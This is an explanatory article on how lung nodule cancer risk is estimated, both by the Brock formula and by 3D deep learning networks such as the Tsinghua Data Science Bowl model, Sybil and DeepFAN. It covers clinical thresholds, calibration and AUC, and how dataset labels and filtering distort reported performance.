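# Estimating the malignancy of lung nodules with 3D deep learning, and how far the risk scores can be trusted

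## What does a lung nodule risk score mean?

A lung nodule risk score is the estimated probability that a nodule on a chest scan is cancer. A lung (or pulmonary) nodule is a roughly round patch of dense tissue up to 30 mm across; doctors call anything larger a mass. Nodules appear on about a quarter of all chest CT scans, and only about 5% of them are malignant, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors. The harmless ones include healed infections, lymph nodes inside the lung and hamartomas, which are benign growths of disordered tissue.

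A single scan rarely shows whether a nodule is cancerous. Doctors use the risk score to decide whether to leave the nodule alone, scan again, take a tissue sample or operate. Formulas such as the Brock model compute the score from the patient's age, the nodule's diameter and a few other facts, while neural networks compute it from the scan itself. Both produce a number between 0 and 100%, but the guidelines that link these numbers to decisions were written when the scores came from formulas.

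### What the scan records

Computed tomography (CT) passes X-rays through the chest from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional grid of values. Each cell of the grid is a voxel, the 3D counterpart of a pixel. A typical slice of the grid has 512 × 512 voxels. If the slice is 35 cm across and 1 mm thick, each voxel is about 0.7 mm wide and 1 mm deep. A scan of 300 such slices has almost 80 million voxels, and a 6 mm nodule takes up roughly 240 of them.

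The value in each voxel expresses how strongly the tissue there weakens the X-ray beam, on a scale of Hounsfield units (HU):

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

Here μ is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which the tissue absorbs and scatters the beam. Water has a value of 0 and air has a value of −1000. Healthy lung is mostly air, so its value is around −850. Soft tissue is a little above 0, and calcium and bone are several hundred or more.

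Radiologists sort nodules by density. A solid nodule is dense enough to hide the blood vessels and airways inside it. A ground-glass nodule is a faint haze in which those vessels remain visible. A part-solid nodule has a solid component within the haze, and "subsolid" covers both part-solid and ground-glass nodules. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pulmonary nodules* that, in a screening program that scanned 57,496 people without symptoms, 30.2% had solid nodules, 5.0% had part-solid ones and 4.2% had pure ground-glass ones. Of the 2,392 people with pure ground-glass nodules, 73 proved to have lung cancer.

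Part-solid nodules carry the highest risk of the three types, and the size and growth of the solid part are the main warning signs. Malignant solid nodules typically double in volume within 400 days. The average is 536 days for malignant part-solid nodules and 669 for malignant ground-glass nodules. Doubling in volume adds only about 26% to the diameter, so an 8 mm nodule grows to about 10 mm. This change is hard to see by eye, and thick slices make it harder because each voxel averages everything inside it, which blends a small solid core with the air around it. US screening guidelines therefore recommend slices no thicker than 1.5 mm.

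### Screening scans and chance findings

Screening programs scan people who have no symptoms but whose age and smoking put them at high risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a yearly low-dose CT for people aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years of smoking (a pack a day for 20 years, or the equivalent) who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The scans use little radiation and follow similar protocols.

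An incidental nodule is one found on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason, such as a suspected blood clot. These scans vary far more than screening scans. Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, gathered scans of 251 patients with incidental nodules from a Dutch university hospital. Only 15% of the scans followed a low-dose protocol, and 54% used an injected contrast agent, which brightens blood vessels. The patients also vary, and some have symptoms, chronic lung disease or an earlier cancer.

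The base rate, meaning the share of cases that are malignant, depends heavily on where the nodules came from. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US trial, 24.2% of low-dose scans were positive, and more than 96% of those were false positives. Among 6,301 nodules of 5 to 15 mm at two Dutch hospitals, 1.1% were stage 1 lung cancers. At the specialist referral clinics that supplied patient data for the TREAT 2.0 model, the base rate was 70%. Two nodules that look the same can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how each patient came to be scanned.

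### Three quantities that share one name

Nodule-level risk, which the Brock model estimates, is the probability that a particular nodule is cancer. To check such an estimate, researchers need to know whether the nodule was cancer, which they learn from a tissue diagnosis or from follow-up. Dinnessen and colleagues, for instance, required either a tissue diagnosis or at least two years of follow-up. In many datasets, "benign" therefore means that no cancer had appeared by the end of follow-up.

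Patient-level risk is the probability that the person has lung cancer now, in any nodule or elsewhere in the lungs. It is at least as high as the risk of the most suspicious nodule, and it rises when several nodules look suspicious. Guidelines differ on how to assess such patients. The British Thoracic Society uses the largest nodule, while the American College of Chest Physicians' *Evaluation Of Individuals With Pulmonary Nodules* (2013) suggests evaluating each nodule individually.

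A person's future risk is the probability of a lung cancer diagnosis over a stated number of years, and it can be estimated without a scan. PLCOm2012, a widely used model, estimates risk over six years from age, education, body mass index, smoking history and similar facts. Screening programs use it to decide whom to invite. The cut-offs are low, at 1.51% in a Manchester program and 2.6% in a large European trial now recruiting, according to Sakoda and Henderson (2025), in *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*. Ye and colleagues warn against using these models to judge a nodule that a scan has already found. A six-year risk of 2% is enough for a smoker to be invited for screening in Manchester, but a nodule with a 2% chance of being cancer would usually lead only to another scan.

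Researchers can also define patient-level risk over a fixed period, for example by counting every cancer diagnosed within a year of the scan. The outcome then includes cancers already visible on the scan and some that grew afterwards.

### The Brock formula

McWilliams and colleagues published the Brock model in 2013. They drew on Canadian screening studies with 12,029 nodules in 2,961 people, and only 144 of those nodules were malignant. The model is a logistic regression: it adds up weighted facts about the patient and the nodule to get a total L, the logarithm of the odds of cancer, and then converts the total into a probability:

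p = e^L / (1 + e^L)

The table lists the coefficients of the full version and applies them to an invented patient. She is 68 and has emphysema (damage to the lungs' air sacs) but no family history of lung cancer. Her scan shows three nodules. The largest is solid and smooth-edged, measures 12 mm and lies in an upper lobe.

| Term | Coefficient | Patient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6.7892 | | −6.7892 |
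| Age, per year above 62 | 0.0287 | 68 | +0.1722 |
| Female sex | 0.6011 | yes | +0.6011 |
| Family history of lung cancer | 0.2961 | no | 0 |
| Emphysema | 0.2953 | yes | +0.2953 |
| Size: (mm/10)^−0.5 − 1.58113883 | −5.3854 | 12 mm | +3.5989 |
| Type: ground-glass / part-solid / solid | −0.1276 / 0.3770 / 0 | solid | 0 |
| Upper lobe | 0.6581 | yes | +0.6581 |
| Nodule count, per nodule above 4 | −0.0824 | 3 | +0.0824 |
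| Spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge) | 0.7729 | no | 0 |
| **Total L** | | | **−1.3812** |

The odds are e^−1.3812, or about 0.25, and the probability is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

Nodule size has the largest effect on the score. The number 1.58113883 is (4/10)^−0.5, so the size term is zero for a 4 mm nodule. Going from 4 mm to 12 mm multiplies the odds of cancer by about 37, whereas spiculation roughly doubles them. The nodule count has a negative coefficient because multiple nodules are more often a sign of old infection than of cancer. A 62-year-old man with four solid 4 mm nodules and none of the listed risk factors has a risk of about 0.1% for each nodule.

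Small changes in the inputs can change the risk score substantially. If the woman's nodule measured 8 mm, her risk would be 7.7%; at 9.5 mm it would be 12%. That 1.5 mm difference is the smallest change that *Navigating pulmonary nodules* treats as real growth, because manual measurements vary so much. If a radiologist judged the edge of the 12 mm nodule to be spiculated, the risk would rise from 20% to 35%. Radiologists often disagree about spiculation, so Dinnessen and colleagues used a version of the model without it. Misapplying the formula can change the score just as much. The reference site Medical Algorithms instructs users to subtract 4 mm from the diameter before transforming it, although the formula's constant already accounts for this. Following that instruction would lower this patient's calculated risk from 20% to 7.7%.

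The formula also reflects the rate of cancer in the group it was built on. Ye and colleagues consider it best suited to nodules on a first screening scan and caution against applying it directly to incidental nodules or in referral clinics.

### What the number triggers

In Britain, doctors use the Brock score to decide how to follow up larger nodules. The British Thoracic Society (BTS) advises no follow-up for nodules under 5 mm and repeat scans for those from 5 mm to just under 8 mm. From 8 mm upward, doctors calculate the Brock risk. Below 10%, they scan again at three months and one year to measure growth. Above 10%, they order a PET-CT scan if the nodule is large enough for the scanner to detect. PET-CT shows how much of an injected radioactive sugar the nodule absorbs, and cancers tend to absorb a lot. Doctors then recalculate the risk with the Herder model, which adds the PET result.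 If the new risk is between 10% and 70%, they usually do a biopsy. Above 70%, the BTS favors surgery, even without a tissue diagnosis. As of late 2026, the BTS website still lists the August 2015 edition of this guideline (BTS, 2015).

US doctors commonly divide risk at 5% and 65%. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* links these cut-offs to the Mayo model, an older formula that uses age, smoking, earlier cancer, diameter, upper-lobe location and spiculation. The usual next step is repeat CT below 5%, PET or a biopsy from 5% to 65%, and surgery above 65% for patients who are fit enough. This practice is based on the College of Chest Physicians' guideline from May 2013, which *Subsolid pulmonary nodules* still cites alongside guidelines from 2026. For incidental nodules, US doctors also rely on the 2017 recommendations of the Fleischner Society, a group of chest-imaging specialists. Those set scan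 intervals by size, type and risk factors and require no calculated probability.

The American College of Radiology's *Lung-RADS* assigns each screening scan result to a category based on the nodule's features, not the patient's age or smoking history. Version 2022, the latest, kept the earlier size thresholds, according to *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025).

| Scheme | Edition | Band | Usual next step |
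|---|---|---|---|
| BTS, Brock risk | August 2015 | under 10% | repeat CT |
| | | over 10% | PET-CT, then the Herder model |
| BTS, Herder risk | August 2015 | under 10% | repeat CT |
| | | 10–70% | biopsy |
| | | over 70% | surgery |
| US clinical practice | May 2013 | under 5% | repeat CT |
| | | 5–65% | PET or biopsy |
| | | over 65% | surgery |
| Lung-RADS 1 and 2 | v2022 | under 1% | next yearly scan |
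| Lung-RADS 3 | v2022 | 1–2% | CT at 6 months |
| Lung-RADS 4A | v2022 | 5–15% | CT at 3 months |
| Lung-RADS 4B and 4X | v2022 | over 15% | further imaging or biopsy |

The percentages beside the Lung-RADS categories are average cancer rates for each group, and no category covers the range between 2% and 5%. Lung-RADS and the Brock model can lead to different next steps, as they do for the invented patient. If this was her first screening scan, her solid 12 mm nodule falls in category 4A, which has a nominal risk of 5–15% and calls for a repeat scan in three months. In Britain, she would be sent for a PET-CT because of her Brock score of 20%. Lung-RADS also uses the average of the nodule's long and short diameters, while the Brock model uses the longest diameter.

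Doctors also don't always follow the schemes. Studies that Patel and Bade cite found that only 38% to 55% of patients with nodules receive care that follows a guideline.

### Checking scores against outcomes

Suppose a model scores six nodules. Two are malignant, with scores of 60% and 15%, and four are benign, with scores of 30%, 8%, 5% and 2%.

Sensitivity is the share of malignant nodules that score above a chosen threshold, and specificity is the share of benign nodules that score below it. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags both cancers and one benign nodule, so sensitivity is 2/2 = 100% and specificity is 3/4 = 75%. At 20%, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity stays at 75%.

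The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant nodule scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six nodules form 2 × 4 = 8 malignant–benign pairs. The malignant nodule scores higher in every pair except the one with the 15% cancer and the 30% benign nodule, so the AUC is 7/8 = 0.875.

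Log loss is the average of a penalty calculated for each nodule. The penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it grows as q falls. It is −ln(0.60) = 0.51 for the cancer scored at 60%, −ln(0.15) = 1.90 for the cancer scored at 15%, and −ln(0.98) = 0.02 for the benign nodule scored at 2%. The average over all six nodules is 0.49, compared with 0.69 for a model that answers 50% every time. Confident mistakes raise log loss sharply. If the cancer scored at 15% had been scored at 1%, log loss would have been 0.94, worse than the model that always answers 50%.

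Halving every score in the example leaves the rankings unchanged, so the AUC stays at 0.875. Log loss rises to 0.67 because the halved scores are less accurate as probabilities. The AUC therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about ten of every 100 nodules that score 10% should be cancers.

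### What errors cost

A false alarm leads to further scans, more radiation and months of worry for the patient, and sometimes to a biopsy or an operation. A needle biopsy through the chest wall can let air in around the lung and collapse it. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* reports that the lung collapses more often after this kind of biopsy than after one through the airways, and that nearly 7% of complications from needle biopsies put the patient in hospital within a week.

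Missing a cancer delays its treatment. Five-year survival is about 65% for early-stage lung cancer and about 10% for late-stage disease. This gap overstates the benefit of earlier treatment because survival is measured from diagnosis, so finding a tumor sooner lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same date. Randomized trials avoid this problem. A meta-analysis of nine trials, described by Sakoda and Henderson, found 16% fewer lung cancer deaths among people offered low-dose CT screening. Long follow-up of the National Lung Screening Trial found that screening prevented one death for every 303 people screened.

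The Brock model's 10% threshold misses some cancers and flags some benign nodules. In Dinnessen and colleagues' test on 49 malignant and 359 benign incidental nodules, it had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 92%. At the 1.1% cancer rate in the Dutch hospitals, 10,000 nodules would include 110 cancers. The threshold would flag about 54 of them, along with about 790 benign nodules. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* reports that 39.2% of 130 patients whose persistent nodules preceded a lung cancer diagnosis had Brock scores below 10%. Everyone in that group had cancer, so the figure measures missed cancers but not false alarms.

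Even correctly identifying a nodule as cancer may bring little benefit, because many subsolid cancers grow so slowly that surgery can wait. Patel and Bade cite a retrospective study of small subsolid nodules with little or no solid tissue, in which five-year event-free survival was 99% to 100% whether doctors operated at once or monitored the nodule.

A threshold puts a relative weight on these errors. Let p be the probability that a nodule is cancer, B the benefit of acting on one that is, and C the harm of acting on one that is not. Acting is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, or when p is greater than C / (B + C). A threshold of 10% therefore implies that catching a cancer is worth nine needless work-ups, which is sensible when the next step is a PET-CT. A threshold of 70% implies that a needless operation does more than twice as much harm as a justified one does good, compared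 with the alternatives of biopsy and waiting. These ratios hold only when the score is a true probability. If only 2% of nodules that score 10% are cancer, doctors who act on those nodules accept 49 needless work-ups for each cancer they catch among them.

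## How does a 3D network score a nodule?

Before the Brock formula can be used, a radiologist must find the nodule, measure it and judge its edge. Li (2025), in *Performance of lung cancer prediction models*, contrasts such formulas with neural networks that work directly on the voxels and need no description of the nodule. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds in scans with known answers and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the log loss.

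Most networks for CT scans are convolutional. A small cube of weights, usually 3 × 3 × 3, slides across the scan. At each position the network multiplies each of the 27 voxels under the cube by the matching weight and adds up the products. The results form a new 3D map, or channel, which may have high values at edges or small bright spots, for example. The next layer slides more cubes over these maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a channel should detect.

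*Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes a network built at Tsinghua University in Beijing that performs every step from raw scan to risk score. It won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a competition in which 1,972 teams predicted from a CT scan whether a patient would receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The network is now old, but its code is public, its steps are easy to follow, and later designs mostly differ from it in which steps they drop or replace.

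### Masking the lungs

Some round structures outside the lungs look like nodules, so the system first erases everything outside the lungs. This step uses ordinary image processing without machine learning. The system smooths each slice and marks the voxels below −600 HU, a value between those of healthy lung and soft tissue. It then groups the marked voxels into connected regions and keeps those of 0.68 to 7.5 liters that lie near the center of the image.

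A nodule attached to the chest wall is as dense as the wall, so this mask would cut it off. To keep such nodules, the software replaces the outline of each lung in most slices with its convex hull, the shape a rubber band stretched around it would take. It then widens the mask by 10 voxels. Near the base of the lungs, where slices are crescent-shaped, the hull can take in too much other tissue. The software keeps the original outline wherever the hull's area is more than 1.5 times that of the original.

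Finally, the software clips the values to between −1200 and 600 HU and rescales them to 0–255. It fills everything outside the mask with 170, which corresponds to 0 HU, so the surroundings look like plain soft tissue. In the widened margin it also replaces values above 210, or about 280 HU, because a piece of rib can look like a calcified nodule.

### Proposing nodules

A whole scan was too large for the memory of the team's graphics processors, so the team trained the detector on cubes of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. If each voxel is 1 mm wide, a cube is about 13 cm across. The team chose 70% of the cubes to contain at least one nodule and cut the other 30% at random to give the detector enough examples of normal lung.

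The detector is a 3D version of the U-Net that shrinks an image and then partly enlarges it again. Four pooling steps each halve the resolution, from 128 cells per side to 8. Two enlarging steps bring it back to 32, each merging in sharper maps from the shrinking steps. The coarse maps can represent a 40 mm mass as a whole, while the sharper ones preserve the position of a 6 mm nodule. At the last merge, the network also receives three channels with each cell's position within the lungs, because location may affect how likely a spot is to be a nodule and to be malignant.

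The output is a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells. At every cell the detector considers three anchor boxes, which are cubes with sides of 10, 30 and 60 mm, so one training cube contains 98,304 anchors. For each anchor the detector computes five numbers. The first, ô, becomes a confidence between 0 and 1 through the same function that the Brock model uses:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−ô)

The other four numbers move and resize the anchor to fit the nodule. If A is the anchor and G the true box, with centers at x, y, z and sides of length r, the targets are:

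d_x = (G_x − A_x) / A_r, and likewise for y and z

d_r = ln(G_r / A_r)

Training compares each anchor with the true box by their intersection over union, which is the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. An anchor with a ratio above 0.5 is a hit, one below 0.02 is a miss, and training ignores those in between. The invented patient's nodule is 12 mm wide. A 10 mm anchor centered 1 mm away along the x-axis lies entirely inside the nodule's box, so its ratio is 1,000 / 1,728, or 0.58, and it is a hit. Its targets are d_x = 0.1 and d_r = 0.18. A 30 mm anchor at the same place has a ratio of 0.06, so training ignores it, and a 60 mm anchor has a ratio of 0.008 and is a miss. The loss for each hit or miss is the log loss on its confidence, and hits add a penalty for errors in position and size.

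Locations without a nodule vastly outnumber those with one, and most are easy to classify. At each training step, the team therefore drew a random pool of these negative examples and trained only on the ones the detector most confidently mistook for nodules. It also sampled nodules larger than 30 mm twice as often as others, and those larger than 40 mm six times as often, because large nodules are rarer in the data but are stronger signs of cancer.

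The system cuts a new scan into overlapping blocks of 208 voxels per side, runs the detector on each block and removes duplicate boxes. On 198 validation patients with 71 nodules, the detector found 86% of the nodules, averaged over settings from one false alarm per eight scans to eight false alarms per scan. The detector's confidence score for each box is the probability that the box contains a nodule, not the probability of cancer.

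### From a crop to a risk score

The system keeps the five proposals with the highest confidence and adds blank images if it has fewer than five. It cuts a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels around each proposal and runs it through the same U-Net. The last shared layer outputs a grid of 24 × 24 × 24 cells with 128 channels. The system takes the central 2 × 2 × 2 cells and keeps the largest of the eight values in each channel, which reduces the nodule to 128 numbers, called features. These cells cover only 8 voxels along each axis, but their values also depend on the surrounding tissue because earlier layers combine information from a much wider area.

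A small classifier turns the list x into a score:

h = f(W₁x + b₁), with 64 values

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₂·h + b₂))

Here f is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂ hold about 8,300 weights. The last line has the same form as the Brock model, which adds up quantities that a doctor can name. The classifier instead adds up 64 quantities learned in training, and no single one has to match anything a radiologist would recognize.

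The system then combines the five scores into one cancer probability for the patient and compares it with the patient's diagnosis. Training adjusts the nodule scores only through this combined probability, because the Data Science Bowl data did not identify which nodule was cancerous.

Liao and colleagues showed a few cases in which the scores followed shape as well as size. A solid, round nodule with a clear border scored lower than two smaller nodules, one spiculated and the other part-solid, as radiologists would expect. These cases were hand-picked, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. The network also lacks information that doctors use, including the patient's age, sex and family history. It processes a single scan, so it cannot measure growth either.

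### Why the two tasks share weights

The competition supplied 1,397 training patients, each with one yes-or-no cancer label. A large 3D network can memorize that many cases without learning anything that applies to new patients, which is known as overfitting. Liao and colleagues therefore reused the detector's U-Net in the classifier and alternated between one pass through the data for detection and one for classification. Because the shared network has to work for both tasks, training on each one limits overfitting on the other.

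Alternating between training the detector and training the classifier caused a problem with batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel using the average and spread of the current batch. After training, the network uses stored running averages of those values. The detector trains on 128-voxel cubes cut from varying places, while the classifier trains on 96-voxel cubes centered on a proposal, so averages taken across both would not fit either one. The team therefore trained the classifier alone first, then froze the stored averages and began to alternate. It also capped the size of each weight update, because each processor could hold only two examples and one unusual example could disrupt training.

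To limit overfitting, the team also used data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training examples. They flipped the cubes in three directions, rotated them by any angle, shifted them slightly and resized them by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. 3D images allow more variations than flat ones, since flips and axis swaps alone give 48 versions of a cube (8 combinations of flips times 6 orders of the axes), compared with 8 of a square.

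| Scheme | Log loss on the 506 test patients |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1.263 |
| The same 30% risk for every patient | 0.613 |
| Augmentation | 0.417 |
| Augmentation and alternating training | 0.406 |
| Three-stage scheme (augmentation, then capped updates, then alternation with fixed averages) | 0.399 |
| The team's competition entry | 0.400 |
| Second-placed team | 0.401 |

The 30% row is a baseline calculated from the cancer rate among the test patients. Without augmentation, the network's loss was about twice this baseline, so it must have given confident wrong answers for many new patients. Augmentation brought the loss down to 0.417, and all the other changes together lowered it by less than 0.02. Liao and colleagues call the gain from alternating training significant, but it is only 0.011 on 506 patients, and chance may account for part of it.

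Resizing can turn a 12 mm nodule into a 9 mm or 15 mm one while the label stays the same. For the invented patient, the Brock risk would be 11% at 9 mm and 30% at 15 mm. This kind of augmentation trains the network to tolerate errors in scale, but probably also to give less weight to size.

### Networks that start from a known nodule

Venkadesh and colleagues introduced the Radboud network, which Dinnessen and colleagues tested on incidental nodules, in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021). It does not detect nodules, so a radiologist or another program supplies the nodule's coordinates, and the software cuts out a block of about 5 cm around them. Some of its networks process flat sections through the block, others process it as a volume, and the software combines their outputs.

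2D slices lose part of the nodule's shape, but developers can start from networks already trained on millions of ordinary photographs. 3D volumes keep the full shape but require networks with more weights, which makes overfitting more likely. *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Dose CT Lung Cancer Screening* (2026), a systematic review, found limited consensus on which architecture to use or whether the input should be 2D, 2.5D (a few neighboring slices) or 3D.

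The larger difference from the Tsinghua network is in training. Venkadesh and colleagues had an outcome for each of their 16,077 nodules, 1,249 of which were malignant, so the network could learn directly from each nodule without having to work out which of five was malignant. According to Grand Challenge's *Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Prediction*, the public page for the software, the developers also rescale the raw output with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve so that scores match observed cancer rates. According to the same page, the network is only for research on nodules from low-dose screening scans, and it gives no reasons for a high score.

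### Networks that score the whole scan

A network can also predict cancer for the patient as a whole instead of scoring individual nodules. *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues, 2019) presented a Google system that does this from the current scan and, if there is one, an earlier scan. The earlier scan lets the system learn from growth, which the Tsinghua network cannot do. If there is no earlier scan, the system fills that input with zeros. Physician's Weekly (2019) reported that one network analyzes the entire volume, a second picks out suspicious regions, and a third combines their outputs into a risk. The architecture diagram reprinted in Lung Cancer News' *Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* (2020) shows two regions per scan.

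*Sybil* (Mikhael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of the same name that predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer for each of the next six years from one low-dose scan alone. According to *Auditing Sybil* (2026), the model uses a 3D version of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, whose output is summarized in two ways. The first takes the largest value of each channel anywhere in the scan. The second takes a weighted average of the regions, with attention weights learned in training. Radiologists had drawn boxes around suspicious spots on scans taken within a year before a cancer diagnosis, and one term of the loss rewards attention that falls inside these boxes.

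Sybil's last layer adds up log odds over the years:

risk by year k = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + h₁ + … + h_k))

Here b is a base value and each h is zero or positive, so the predicted risk never falls from one year to the next. If b + h₁ is −3.5 and h₂ is 0.5, the risk is 2.9% after one year and 4.7% after two. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from five separately trained copies of the network.

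Sybil estimates cancer risk for a whole scan rather than for a single nodule. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) used Sybil's first-year risk as the closest match to the other models it tested, which estimate whether cancer is present now. A whole-scan risk can reflect damage anywhere in the lungs, even when no nodule is visible, but it does not identify which nodule to biopsy.

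*LungEvaty* (2025) compared a whole-lung network trained with and without the boxes. The boxes modestly improved predictions for the first four years, but the version without them did better for years five and six. Cancers diagnosed within a year or two are often already visible as nodules, while a cancer that appears in year six may have had no visible spot to box at the time of the scan.

### Transformers and ensembles

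*DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that goes back to analyzing a single nodule but processes more of the area around it. China's medical device regulator has approved DeepFAN. The software resamples the scan to 0.6 mm voxels and cuts out a cube around the nodule measuring 128 voxels, or about 7.7 cm, per side. Two networks then process the cube in parallel.

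DeepFAN's first network is a vision transformer, which splits an image into blocks and computes how strongly each block should influence every other one. It uses only eight blocks, which meet at the center of the cube, so each holds about an eighth of the nodule and a large share of its surroundings. The second is a 3D convolutional network that must also predict three features radiologists describe: spiculation, density and lobulation (a scalloped edge). The loss penalizes errors in these features, so part of DeepFAN learns the kind of description that the Brock model gets from a radiologist. A third network combines nine lists of 64 numbers from the transformer with three from the convolutional network to produce the probability of cancer.

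Zhu and colleagues found that the transformer's features, which cover the wider area, contributed more to the result than the local ones. A nodule's surroundings can contain real evidence, such as blood vessels that run into it, but also coincidental patterns in the training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful learning with sure data for lung nodule diagnosis*, mapped which voxels drove a standard network's output and found that it had classified some benign nodules correctly based on tissue outside them. They then added a loss term that penalizes reliance on the background. DeepFAN's designers instead enlarged the background. A map of influential voxels cannot show which choice is right, because it can highlight the same region whether the network relies on real evidence or on a coincidence. Tests on scans from other hospitals are more informative, since coincidences are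 less likely to recur there.

Other recent systems combine many models. In *Rethinking Lung Cancer Screening* (2025), Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Median Technologies, describe an ensemble of small networks and feature-based models that finds and scores nodules. They trained and tested it on 25,709 scans with 69,449 marked nodules. They criticize the Tsinghua network, Ardila's system and Sybil for giving only patient-level predictions. This is not quite right for the Tsinghua network, which computes a score for each nodule, though those scores were not trained on diagnoses of individual nodules.

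*Tri-Reader* (Tushar and Lo, 2026) uses cancer scores to help shorten the list of candidate nodules given to human annotators. Two detectors process each scan, and any spot both find goes on the list with a confidence of 1.0. If only one detector finds a spot, two malignancy classifiers score it, and an average of at least 0.20 puts it on the list with a confidence of 0.5. The remaining spots can still qualify on their average detection score, with a confidence of 0.2. On one test set, this cut the list from 23 candidates per scan to 13. The confidences are fixed labels for the three ways a spot can qualify and should not be read as cancer risks.

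### What the labels record

A network learns to reproduce its labels, and the word "malignant" has different meanings in different datasets.

| Dataset | Label "malignant" | Label "benign" | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI, as Tripodi and colleagues filtered it | average radiologist rating above 3.5 out of 5 | average rating below 2.5 | 47% of 809 nodules |
| Data Science Bowl, test set | patient diagnosed within a year | no diagnosis within a year | 30% of 506 patients |
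| National Lung Screening Trial, as used for the Radboud network | tissue diagnosis | tissue diagnosis or at least two years of follow-up | 7.8% of 16,077 nodules |
| DeepFAN | tissue diagnosis | tissue diagnosis | 78% of 11,438 nodules |

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of scans on which up to four radiologists marked each nodule and rated its likelihood of malignancy from 1 to 5, assuming the patient was a 60-year-old male smoker. Only 157 patients have a recorded diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues call such ratings "unsure data" and argue that a network trained on them can only imitate radiologists. The Tsinghua team used LUNA16, a subset of this collection, but only to teach the detector where nodules are, so the ratings were not a problem there.

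The Data Science Bowl data included true diagnoses but no nodule locations. The team needed locations for its detector because the Bowl's nodules differed from those in LUNA16. They were larger, averaging 13.7 mm in diameter against 8.3 mm, and some were on the main airways, where LUNA16 has almost none. Team members marked 832 nodules by hand, though they had no professional knowledge of lung cancer diagnosis, and they accepted that this would add considerable noise.

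Training on patient labels relies on comparison across patients, an approach called multiple instance learning. Suppose a cancer patient has five proposals and only one is the tumor. The patient's label doesn't identify which one. But nodules that look like the other four also appear in patients without cancer, and training on those patients lowers the scores of such nodules. Over many patients, the scores of harmless-looking nodules fall and those of tumors rise. With fewer than 2,000 patients, the network has little chance to learn the right scores for rare types of nodule this way.

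The National Lung Screening Trial confirmed cancers by biopsy or surgery but did not record nodule coordinates, so researchers had to locate the nodules afterwards. For DeepFAN's test on these scans, a radiologist searched the affected lobe of each cancer patient for the tumor. Two medical students located the benign nodules from the trial's notes on lobe and slice number, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. Google's researchers avoided this problem by labeling whole scans. *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning* (Ardila, Choi and colleagues, 2018) counted a scan as positive if a biopsy confirmed lung cancer in the same screening year. Its scans came from 14,863 patients, 620 of whom developed cancer.

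Benign labels in the trial depend on how long researchers followed a nodule before calling it benign. Zhang and colleagues required at least one year of follow-up, while the Radboud network's developers required two. An 8 mm ground-glass cancer that doubled in volume at the average rate, once every 669 days, would measure 9.1 mm after one year, a change too small to count as real growth, and 10.3 mm after two. A one-year rule would therefore label some slow cancers benign, and a network trained on those labels would learn to give similar nodules low scores.

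DeepFAN's labels avoid this problem because a pathologist examined every nodule. But doctors seldom remove or biopsy a nodule that looks harmless, so 78% of the nodules were malignant, which may have shaped what the network learned. Zhu and colleagues found that the odds of a cancer prediction were 18 times higher for ground-glass nodules than for solid ones. In the Brock model, which was built from screening data, ground-glass nodules have slightly lower odds of cancer than solid ones. A likely explanation is that surgeons mostly remove ground-glass nodules after they have persisted or grown for months, by which time few benign ones remain.

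### Leaving out the uncertain nodules

Studies that use LIDC-IDRI usually turn the ratings into two classes and discard nodules with intermediate ratings. Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh (2026), in *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification*, kept only nodules that all four radiologists marked. They called a nodule benign if its average rating was below 2.5 and malignant if above 3.5, and excluded the rest to reduce label noise. This left 809 nodules, 428 benign and 381 malignant.

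The rule removes hard cases where every radiologist was unsure (four ratings of 3) or where they disagreed (for example, ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5), because both average 3. Requiring all four radiologists to mark a nodule also removes faint or small ones that some of them overlooked or did not consider nodules.

Tripodi and colleagues split the data into training, validation and test sets after this filtering, so the test set contains no uncertain nodules either. In the earlier example of six nodules, the model wrongly scored a benign nodule (30%) higher than a cancer (15%). If radiologists had given both a middling rating, the filter would have removed them. The AUC would then rise from 0.875 to 1, and log loss would fall from 0.49 to 0.17, with no change to the model.

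A network trained to match radiologists' ratings will tend to do worse on the nodules that puzzle radiologists, though the overlap won't be exact. Performance figures from filtered data are therefore probably too good. The filter also removes the nodules for which a doctor most needs a score, since a nodule that four radiologists agree on seldom needs a further assessment by software.

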